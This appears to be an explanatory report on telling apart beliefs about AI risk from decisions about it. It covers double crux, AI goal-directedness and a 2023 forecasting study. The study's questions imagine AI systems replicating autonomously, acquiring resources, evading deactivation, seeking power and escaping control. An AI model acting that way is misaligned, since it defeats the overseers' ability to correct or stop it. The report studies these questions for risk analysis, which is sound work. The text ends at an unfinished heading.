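# Belief cruxes and action cruxes in disagreements over AI safety strategy

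## What a crux is, and what the dispute over AI goals is about

People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what anyone should do about it, but answering the first question often doesn't settle the second. One legislator might put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 40 per cent and another at half of one per cent, yet both could support a bill that requires AI companies to report serious accidents to a regulator. The second legislator would be consistent, because reporting takes little effort and a 1 in 200 chance of losing everybody is still high. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, reasoned similarly in *Principles for the AGI race* about the Trinity nuclear test, which some scientists had feared might ignite the atmosphere. He wrote that even a 1 in 1000 chance of doom would likely have been too high.

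Suppose two donors both put the probability at 10 per cent. One gives money to a laboratory that promises to build advanced AI carefully, because she thinks someone will build it anyway. The other funds a campaign to stop everyone, including that laboratory, from building it. Comparing their probabilities would not explain the disagreement, which is about whether a halt could hold.

A risk estimate here is a person's probability that AI causes a specific catastrophe by a specific date. It should be a number, because verbal estimates can hide disagreement. Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s, found that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

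### Crux and double crux

The Kent story appears in the material from which the AI safety community took the word "crux". The Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a technique called double crux for people who are stuck in a disagreement. *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien's chapter in the centre's handbook, starts with Alice, who wants more money for space exploration, and Bob, who thinks it is a decadent waste. Repeating these conclusions doesn't resolve their disagreement, so Sabien suggests they ask what they would need to know about the universe to settle it.

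A belief A usually rests on other beliefs, B, C and D. One of these is a crux if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about A. A double crux is a single proposition that is a crux for both parties and about which they disagree. To find one, the two people first pin down what they disagree about, using specific cases where they can. They list their own cruxes separately, compare lists, and then imagine learning whether B is true, to check whether they would really change their minds about A. Sometimes a person finds that they wouldn't, and discovers another reason they believe A. According to Sabien, the two have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if nobody yet knows whether the "if" is true. He presented the technique as tentative, with no formal study behind it.

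His example is the statement that school uniforms prevent bullying. Both parties agree that schools should have uniforms if it is true and should not if it is false.

Whether uniforms prevent bullying is a factual question that a researcher could measure, while whether schools should have uniforms is a choice. The answer to the first question settles the second only if the two people also tacitly agree that less bullying is worth the price of the clothes, that no cheaper measure would work as well, and that there is no other good reason for uniforms. Without those agreements, two parents can both believe that uniforms cut bullying by a tenth and still disagree about whether that is worth 200 dollars a child. Two others can disagree completely about whether uniforms prevent bullying and both vote for them, because one of them is tired of arguing about clothes every morning.

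Sabien's practical advice doesn't distinguish the two either. He suggests replacing "Should schools have dress codes?" with "Do dress codes affect student focus?", which turns a question about a choice into one about a fact. He also suggests thinking in terms of actions rather than beliefs where possible, because people can evaluate "we should do X before Y" more easily than they can agree on "X is better than Y". And he says two people disagree if one is 60 per cent sure of something and the other is 90 per cent sure, even if neither has a decision to make. Failing to distinguish them does little harm when two people only want to understand each other. It matters more when someone has to choose which questions about AI deserve years of research, because the answer that would most change people's estimates may not change what anyone plans to do.

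### Belief cruxes and action cruxes

A belief crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's risk estimate. An action crux is a question whose answer would change which available option a person or body should choose. Neither term seems to be established, so this report uses them as defined here. For the two donors, whether a halt could hold is an action crux. It might also be a belief crux, if learning the answer would substantially change their 10 per cent risk estimate.

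The nearest phrase in common use is "decision-relevant". A wiki page, *List of disagreements in AI safety*, uses it for the questions that serve as section headings, and keeps "cruxes" for the innermost sub-questions, whose answers would determine the answers to all the others. One heading, "Probability of doom", calls for an estimate, while others are about how promising a particular line of research is, which is close to the question of whether to fund it. The question "will AGI be agent-like?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can) appears under a research programme on the design of reliable agents. A closely related question, how likely training is to produce systems that do their own optimising, appears under the probability of doom. The page therefore treats AI goals as relevant to both a choice of research and a risk estimate.

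An action crux always belongs to somebody with options, so it helps to say who the somebodies are.

Funders are foundations, individual donors and government research agencies. They choose whether to pay for research into how models work internally, tests for dangerous abilities, policy work, campaigns, the training of new researchers, or work on problems unrelated to AI. Their money is limited, so when they fund one project they have to turn down another.

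Laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, decide whether to train a larger one, how long to test it before release, who gets access, how much it may do without human approval, and how closely to watch it while it works.

Legislators can require disclosure, testing, outside audits or licences. They can also make companies liable for harm, ban certain kinds of system, or rely on existing law.

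These bodies need different things to be true before they act, and they differ in how high a risk must be to justify a measure. If the accident-reporting bill is the only proposal before a legislature, a discovery about how AI systems form goals may not change any votes. The same discovery could matter a good deal to a laboratory deciding whether to let a model run unsupervised for a week. Many people who publish risk estimates make neither kind of decision. They have many belief cruxes but hardly any action cruxes, at least in their professional work.

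### Will AI still be a tool?

The dispute over whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own is a good test of the distinction. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, put it plainly in a May 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, when she asked whether future AI will "still basically be tools" or something else (Toner, 2025). This was one of three technical questions that she thought underlay many other disagreements. Her question was about how the technology will develop. She deliberately left out people's probabilities of doom, which she did not find productive to debate, and what anyone should do about AI.

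Toner called the tool view a very reasonable starting point, since nearly all AI systems of the time worked that way. A person opened an app, typed a question, read the answer and closed the app. If that continues, she argued, nobody needs to spend much time on what goals an AI system has. People would stay central, and the concerns would be who uses the system, for what, and how it might malfunction. But she also gave reasons to doubt that it will continue, including commercial pressure to build systems that carry out long, complicated tasks with little review. Between the tool and what some people call a second species, she placed an intermediate possibility, an optimisation process like a market or a bureaucracy. A bureaucracy has no mind, but people can't pick it up and put it down as they can a tool, and it makes sense to ask what it is optimising for.

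The word "tool" carries both a forecast and a recommendation, as in the uniforms example. Toner quoted Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, who describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The "can" is a claim about the world and the "should" is a policy. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* emphasises the policy, arguing that people must ensure AI remains a human tool by closing off the development of uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to stop being a tool if nobody intervenes may be the person most determined to keep it one. So two people can both favour AI as a tool while holding opposite forecasts.

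The question is slightly different in the listing for Toner's written version, a month after the talk. There, it is whether thinking of AI as a tool will keep making sense. That is a question about which description is useful, and describing AI in terms of goals can be useful even if the description isn't true in every sense.

### Three senses of having a goal

The wiki page's compiler suspected that some, perhaps most, disagreements in the field are confusions over definitions. The word "goal" is a likely source of such confusion. A person who says an AI system has goals may mean that its behaviour reliably reaches some outcome, that it has an internal representation of a target, or that it has a mind that wants something.

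The behavioural sense is the most modest. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an essay on Cold Takes, a blog about AI and the long-run future, explains it with a chess program. The program "aims" for checkmate in that it makes choices, calculations and even plans that lead there, without any human-like motive. In this sense, a system is goal-directed to the degree that it selects its behaviour to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances and obstacles.

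Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned the idea into a measure. A decision D is goal-directed with respect to a utility function U, a rule that scores outcomes, to the extent that the hypothesis "D is optimising U" predicts D well. In their example, a mouse is in a maze with some cheese. Its goal-directedness is lowest if it wanders at random and highest if it takes the uniquely best turn every time.

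Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise two problems with the example. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random wandering looks the same as single-minded pursuit, though they grant that this case depends on how one formalises it. Their more serious worry is that a walk to the cheese fits several goals equally well, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or ending hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. That is a strong conclusion, but a legislator or a laboratory may need only to predict what a system will do next, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating the measures as practical tools.

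Still, a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point without representing the bottom as a goal. This is one reason to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid and had it walk to a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was tracking the goal and not some quirk of the layout. But when the grid offered two equally short routes and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect an association left over from training, since keys tend to mean progress in games.

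They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the map. The better type of probe recovered the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares and placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the map the probe had recovered. A system can therefore have a goal and still miss it because its internal map is wrong. Safety researchers also worry about the reverse, that a system with some other internal goal might behave impeccably whenever good behaviour served that goal.

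The study is far from showing that the model has goals of its own, since the researchers specified the goal square in the prompt. They also couldn't change the model's moves by altering its activations in a single layer, only in all layers at once, so they leave open whether the internal map causes the behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt the whole approach. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They argue that the same goal can be implemented in so many ways that there is no signature to find. This is a reason not to expect a general-purpose goal detector soon, though it doesn't contradict the grid-world result, since reading a model's raw weights is different from reading its activations as it runs.

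In the third sense, having a goal requires having a mind. In a 2014 essay, the philosopher John Searle dismissed the idea of superintelligent computers that decide to destroy humanity, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires and motivations". A post on Oxford University Press's blog, which quotes the essay to dispute it, traces the claim to his 1980 Chinese room argument. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions correctly by following rules for shuffling symbols, but he understands nothing. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

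Other philosophers explain the mental sense in terms of the more modest ones. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes dispositionalists, who judge whether a system believes or intends something by how it is disposed to act, from representationalists, who look for the right internal representations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, examine both approaches and argue that large language models satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of representation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as one that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It allows that training could produce internal states that play the role of beliefs, even if the training procedure makes no reference to belief. It also records the objection that a system's outputs may not reflect any stable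 internal state.

Which sense matters depends on the argument. Much of the worry about AI goals rests on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system trying to prove theorems and a system trying to make money could both do more with more computers, and neither could continue if someone switched it off. The hypothesis doesn't require the system to feel or want anything.

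Whether machines can have minds is an action crux only if the danger from AI depends on a machine that wants things. In *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good), the poster treats the question as a crux for the whole community, suggesting that if Searle is right, many of them are perhaps wasting a lot of time and energy. But Searle's own essay describes a danger that doesn't depend on machines wanting anything, since he found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious mind had programmed to kill every human in sight.

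## Belief cruxes: findings that would change a risk estimate

By Sabien's definition, a question is a crux if learning the answer would change your mind, and otherwise it isn't. But a risk estimate can move a little or a lot, so a question can be a belief crux to a greater or lesser degree. Call the catastrophe U and a possible finding C. Anyone who estimates the probability of U also has, at least implicitly, one estimate if C is true and another if C is false. The further apart these two estimates are, the stronger the crux. The probability of C also matters, because someone who is nearly sure of the answer doesn't expect learning it to change their estimate much.

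Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance of C at 20 per cent. If C happened, her estimate would drop to 6.2 per cent, and if it didn't, her estimate would rise to 29.7 per cent. Weighting each figure by its likelihood gives

0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 1.24 + 23.76 = 25

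which is where she started. It has to be. If the weighted average came to 20, she would already expect to end up at 20 on average, and she should lower her estimate today. So a question that could lower her estimate must also be able to raise it. Here she has a one-in-five chance of falling 18.8 points and a four-in-five chance of rising 4.7, so she expects to move about 7.5 points one way or the other. In general, if q is the probability of C, the expected movement is 2q(1 − q) times the gap between the two conditional estimates. For a given gap, that is largest when C is as likely as not.

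Percentage points are a poor unit for very small risks. Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18, so they used a logarithmic measure. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it out in terms of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50 per cent:

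H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

Informativeness = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the person's current estimate, p₁ is her estimate if C is true, and p₀ is her estimate if C is false. The formula gives how much she expects learning whether C is true to reduce her uncertainty about U. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "value of information", but "informativeness" is less likely to confuse, because in decision theory the value of information is how much someone expects the answer to improve her choice.

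In base-10 logarithms, the entropy of the woman's forecast in the example is 0.244 now, and she expects it to be 0.232 after she learns about C. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.244, so C is about 5 per cent as informative as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues report most of their results as percentages of this maximum.

Those percentages need careful interpretation when the two people start far apart. In a second example, C again has a 20 per cent chance of happening. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent would move to 3.37 per cent if C happened and to 0.41 per cent if it didn't. The sceptic expects to move less than one percentage point, yet the question removes about 9 per cent of their uncertainty because they had so little to begin with. In absolute units, it is less than a fifth as informative as the first question.

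Other measures exist, and Dai and colleagues warn that they can rank the same questions differently. A likelihood ratio, for instance, shows how strongly a finding would favour one hypothesis over another but ignores how likely anyone is to make that finding. More fundamentally, people may not have single probabilities to put into the formula. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main uncertainty about AI is ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one face and might have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Someone who holds a range like that about AI could learn something important that narrows the range without moving its midpoint, and a measure based on single estimates would miss the change.

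### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues did their study for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. In a tournament the year before, AI experts had estimated a much higher risk of extinction from AI than superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events), and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough, so the institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

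Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and the researchers expected their estimates to exceed 10 per cent. This group was made up of safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the search for them began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the sample can't show how common either view is.

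The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below a trillion dollars a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. This definition excludes many terrible outcomes. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median estimate rose to 1 per cent among sceptics and 32 per cent among concerned participants.

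For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, one from each side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and allotted about an hour each to four questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what the risk would be given a "yes". The researchers used the averaging rule to infer the risk given a "no".

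By the end, the median concerned estimate had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent and the median sceptical estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The two groups' estimates still didn't overlap, since the highest sceptical estimate was 2 per cent and the lowest concerned estimate was 2.4 per cent. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4.

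Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of this. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own, though some participants still complained that their opponents had missed the point. It also isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end this way. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent that they hadn't, and 41 per cent gave some version of "it's complicated".

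### Why the two groups had different cruxes

The example of the woman at 25 per cent shows roughly how informative the best questions in the study were. Participants' most informative questions scored a median of 5.29 per cent of the maximum among the concerned and 9.53 per cent among the sceptics. But people in the same group had different best questions, so no single question due to resolve by 2030 was nearly as informative for a whole group.

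For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals) would say by 2030 that their own risk estimates had halved. It scored 2.43 per cent. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more, which scored 1.15 per cent. Each group would change its estimate if people like themselves changed theirs. The sceptics gave no weight to the alignment researchers' opinions, and one of them, under the alias Gus, said it would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds. That is a fair objection to both questions, because they identify whom a person trusts but not what would change the trusted people's minds.

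The groups' other cruxes follow from the reasons for their estimates. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because killing every human is hard, so they would revise their estimates if superforecasters came to expect a technology that could do it. They also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, and would do the same if one autonomously swung an election. The concerned group thought the main difficulty was alignment. A theoretical solution to it that most careful thinkers accepted would take the group's median estimate to 2 per cent. Both groups gave such a solution a 5 per cent chance, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate.

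Rosenberg and colleagues link this to what each group counts as evidence, with the concerned group readier to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps and the sceptics wanting demonstrations. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested instead that someone who predicts a break with all of history needs a theory of why it will come, while someone who doesn't can point to the record. If so, the concerned group may not favour theory in general and might argue like sceptics about other subjects. The study covered only AI, so we can't use it to distinguish between the two explanations.

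Low estimates also limit how far a sceptic can expect to move. A person at 0.1 per cent can't consistently give more than a 10 per cent chance to learning something that would put them above 1 per cent, because that possibility alone would push their average above 0.1. The sceptics did have what the researchers call red flags, such as AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, which would raise their median estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. But they gave those events only a 0.25 per cent chance, so the question scored close to zero.

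People can agree that a question is informative but disagree about whether a yes would raise or lower the risk. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. For the concerned group, the question's informational value was 8.93 per cent of the maximum, higher than that of any question due to be resolved by 2030. Yet across both groups, ten people would take such growth as a bad sign, eight as a good sign and four as neither. Some reasoned that AI able to produce that growth would be dangerously powerful, others that people must have managed to control it.

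### The questions about power-seeking and shutdown

Several of the questions are relevant to whether AI systems will pursue their own goals, or at least behave as instrumental convergence predicts. The table gives the group medians.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptics) | Share of maximum informativeness (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation (one-hour forecast) | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
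| The same, with slightly different wording (ten-minute forecast) | 40% / 1% | 1.74% / 0.05% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it displays power-seeking behaviour | 30% / 5% | 0.38% / 0.04% |
| At least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of models showing convergent instrumental subgoals | 65% / 14% | 0% / 0% |
| At least 40 per cent of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation | 50% / 30% | 0% / 0% |

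The two zeros at the bottom are surprising, because both groups considered instrumental convergence important to the risk. The wording of the questions seems to be the reason. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce and so wouldn't update much on them, and another objected that everything depended on who judged what counted. People can't learn much about the danger from a "yes" they expect whether or not AI is dangerous. Another question about the same hypothesis, on a set of abilities that could let a real system escape control, did much better.

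The first two rows also show how rough the numbers are. The two questions are nearly the same, but the sceptics' median score rose from 0.05 to 0.90 per cent when they spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes. With eleven people in a group, small changes in a few answers can move the median a long way, and Rosenberg and colleagues say that many of the questions can't be reliably told apart. This evidence doesn't justify ranking the middle of their list.

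### The best shared crux

The question about evaluators came closest to a crux for both sides. It refers to ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or any project with similar aims. In 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, one of the question's two versions would narrow the disagreement more than any other question.

The researchers measured narrowing with what they call the value of discrimination. Take two people with estimates a and b. How much would the first gain, in a logarithmic score for accuracy, by adopting b if the second is right, and how much would the second gain by adopting a if the first is right? The two gains add up to a measure of disagreement:

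D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

Discrimination = D now − [c × D if "yes" + (1 − c) × D if "no"]

The researchers calculated c, the probability of a "yes", from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive result means the two should disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative result means they should disagree more.

The pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.20 per cent, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake gave the question a 15 per cent chance of a "yes" and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent, which pool to 22.17 per cent. After a "yes", Yael would go up to 30.5 per cent and Blake to 0.22, widening the gap to about 30 points. After a "no", Yael would go down to 19.4 per cent and Blake would hardly move, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. On the logarithmic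 scale, the expected disagreement shrinks by 5.35 per cent, which the researchers apply to the original gap to get 21.48 points. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by the pooled probability, gives 21.67. By either method, the best shared question in the study should reduce the 22.7-point gap by roughly one point.

Yael does not expect to be persuaded, since the risk estimates of 30.5 per cent after a "yes" and 19.4 per cent after a "no", weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average back to the starting 22.9 per cent. The expected gap narrows because the pooled probability of a "yes", 22.17 per cent, is lower than Yael's. The convergence therefore comes mostly from the possibility that the concerned are too pessimistic about what evaluators will find by 2030 and would then lower their risk estimates slightly.

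The same arithmetic explains how answering a question can increase disagreement. Riley, at 30 per cent, would drop to 15 if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8 if they didn't. Claire, at 0.0000001 per cent, wouldn't move in either case and thought a halving very unlikely. Pooling their odds makes it likely that the researchers won't halve their estimates, which moves Riley further from Claire, and the measure of disagreement grows by about 10 per cent.

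The Forecasting Research Institute's explanation for why it found no better crux doesn't hold in general. It suggests that if one question could settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. In a counterexample from the same study, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 per cent. Both think catastrophe is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob 44 per cent. Almost all of their disagreement will be gone by 2030, because they will know whether the growth happened.

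Among the real participants, most of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics would remain whatever evaluators found, because the groups disagree about what finding the dangerous abilities would mean for the risk by 2100 as well as about whether evaluators will find them. If evaluators found them, the median estimate would be 25 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent among the sceptics. If they didn't, the medians would be 22.78 and 0.10 per cent. (Each figure is a separate median, so a group's two figures needn't average back to its starting estimate.)

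Participants who disagreed about the risk may not have had the same finding in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a "yes" as a system resisting a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may picture a "yes" that holds only on a technicality. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement raised a similar problem with the question about evaluators. On one reading, part of that question was much harder than the rest and would take a human team of engineers. Some concerned participants would also find a "yes" to that question reassuring, because it would suggest that the evaluators were catching dangerous behaviour in time.

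Most of the questions run until 2030. They can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" before the deadline, and on the best shared crux a "no" would bring the groups closer together than a "yes" would. The researchers also didn't ask how participants would respond to several answers at once. Three surprises in the same direction might move a sceptic much further than the separate scores suggest, or hardly further than one would if all three had the same cause.

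Good questions are hard to find in other fields too. Dai and colleagues had eight language models propose questions that would help predict 293 events on Polymarket, a prediction market, and measured how far the market's price moved when each answer came in. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Stronger models found better questions, though, so someone may still improve on the 2023 list.

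### Are there any single cruxes?

Some critics think searching for a crux is misguided. One widely discussed objection to double crux is that a careful person's view of a hard question usually rests on many considerations, so losing any one of them would not overturn it. For example, someone who doubts that God exists may think the existence of evil is the best argument for doubt, yet still doubt after giving up that argument. This would make single cruxes rare and double cruxes even rarer.

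Cruxes can also be one-sided. Two people might bet on whether a research institute will produce good work. The one who thinks it won't might change his mind about the institute completely if he lost, while the other could lose and still favour it for other reasons. People often agree that a consideration supports a conclusion but disagree about how strongly. A convinced atheist and a hesitant one can both count evil as evidence against God, though only the first finds it overwhelming.

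The critic then derived a test for cruxes. If giving up C would make you give up B, you can't be more confident of B than of C. Suppose someone says their crux for opposing a tax rise is that it would cause a recession. If they are 90 per cent sure that the tax rise would be bad but only 60 per cent sure that it would cause a recession, the recession can't be a crux, because much of their confidence must come from somewhere else. The critic offered to bet that over a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would fail this test. He thought people should list their strongest considerations instead of looking for cruxes, and discuss first the ones that most affect their confidence.

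A person who taught double crux at the centre's workshops accepted much of this in the comments, including that cruxes are often one-sided. But he had found that disputes come down to a single consideration more often than one might think, and that a long list of reasons can hide it. For example, he had many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and his general trust in science. If he learned that he was on the moon, all of these reasons would become irrelevant, though none would be false. People in a stubborn disagreement may likewise accept the same evidence but differ over whether it applies to their situation, and they may not notice because each takes their assumptions about the situation for granted.

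The forecasting study gives the critic considerable support. No single question came close to settling the matter for either group, and most of the strongest questions were strong for only one group. Measuring cruxes by degree answers the point about strength, because a question can score well without moving anyone's estimate past 50 per cent. It also makes the test unnecessary, since nobody has to claim that their estimate would collapse without C.

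The two groups in the study also seem to have reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups gave roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Either group could accept the other's facts and still deny that they were relevant, and it is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would settle which starting point is right.

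The teacher also said that double crux works best when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do. The study's measures don't cover that case, because both formulas use only probabilities and leave out the available options and their costs. The woman at 25 per cent has a strong belief crux by the study's standards, but learning the answer wouldn't improve her choice if she would fund the same research at 6.2 per cent as at 29.7.

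## Action cruxes: findings that would change a decision

Before ordering a test, a doctor should ask whether any result would change the treatment. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for clinicians, gives the example of a patient with typical angina, a chest pain closely linked to exertion, who has a 90 per cent chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise this to 98 per cent and a normal one would lower it to 76 per cent. Most doctors would start treatment at a probability well below 76 per cent, so the patient would get the same drugs whatever the result.

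Formally, C is an action crux for a decider if no single available option is best both given C and given not-C. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes are for the decider, weighted by their probability. For the doctor, prescribing the drugs is best after either result, so the result isn't an action crux. It could be one for a surgeon who would operate on the same patient at 98 per cent but not at 76.

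### What an answer is worth

The definition says only whether an answer could change a choice. To find out how much the answer is worth, compare how well the decider expects to do if she learns it first with how well she expects to do if she has to choose without it:

Decision value of information = E[max over a of U(a, given the answer)] − max over a of E[U(a)]

Here a stands for any of the available options, U(a) is the utility of choosing it, and E is the average over the possible answers. If C has probability q, the first term is

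q × (utility of the best option given C) + (1 − q) × (utility of the best option given not-C)

and the second is the utility of the one option that does best on average across both possibilities. The difference can't be negative, because whatever she would have chosen in ignorance is still available after she hears the answer. It is zero if one option is best in both cases. Otherwise, unless she was already certain of the answer, it is positive. So a question she is unsure about is an action crux exactly when its decision value is above zero.

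In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the decision theorist Ronald Howard explained the idea with the example of a construction company bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder. A spy offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The most the company should pay is the difference between its expected profit with that figure and without it. Howard's answer is a price, while the formula above gives a gain in utility, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* warns that this difference can be important when people's attitudes to risk matter. The examples below avoid the problem by measuring the downsides of each precaution in the same units as the harm it is meant to prevent.

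The statistician I. J. Good published the general proof a year later, in a three-page note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse. You could work out its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that and everything else you know. Each calculation may be correct relative to its evidence, so why prefer the second? Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to do better if the evidence might change the choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

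Skyrms sets out the proof's limits in *The Value of Knowledge*. The decider must expect to respond sensibly to what she learns, and finding out must not change the thing she wants to know about. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. Letting an AI system loose on the internet to learn whether it would seize power has the same drawback.

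The result also assumes that people have exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't generalise to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. This is a problem for AI, where an honest estimate may be a wide range. The calculations below use exact numbers, but anyone whose estimate is a range can repeat them with both ends of it.

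### The decision threshold

Many decisions about risk come down to whether to pay for some protection. Put the harm of the catastrophe at 1 and let p be its probability if nobody intervenes. An intervention removes a fraction r of the risk and costs c, measured on the same scale, so c = 0.01 means that the intervention itself is one hundredth as bad as the catastrophe. The expected loss is p without the intervention and p(1 − r) + c with it. The intervention is worth its cost when

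p(1 − r) + c < p

which simplifies to

p > c / r

The ratio c/r is the decision threshold. It is low for a cheap or effective measure, so even a small risk can justify one, but it takes a large risk to justify a measure that is expensive or weak.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a similar threshold for medicine in the 1970s: how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, count the model among the most important advances in medical decision-making, though they note that doctors haven't used it widely in practice. They give the formula as

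threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The intervention above has a net benefit of r − c if the catastrophe was coming and a net harm of c if it wasn't. Putting these into the formula gives c/r again. Djulbegovic and colleagues also derive a version for conditions that doctors define by the event they want to prevent, such as a second blood clot. In that version, the threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents, which has the same form as c/r.

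Doctors sometimes treat a disease even when the chance that the patient has it is low. Some patients with a suspected clot in the lung are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many physicians say they would give such a patient drugs against clotting if the chance of a clot were as little as 5 to 10 per cent. Similarly, someone can support a costly measure against AI without believing that a catastrophe is coming.

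### Four invented cases

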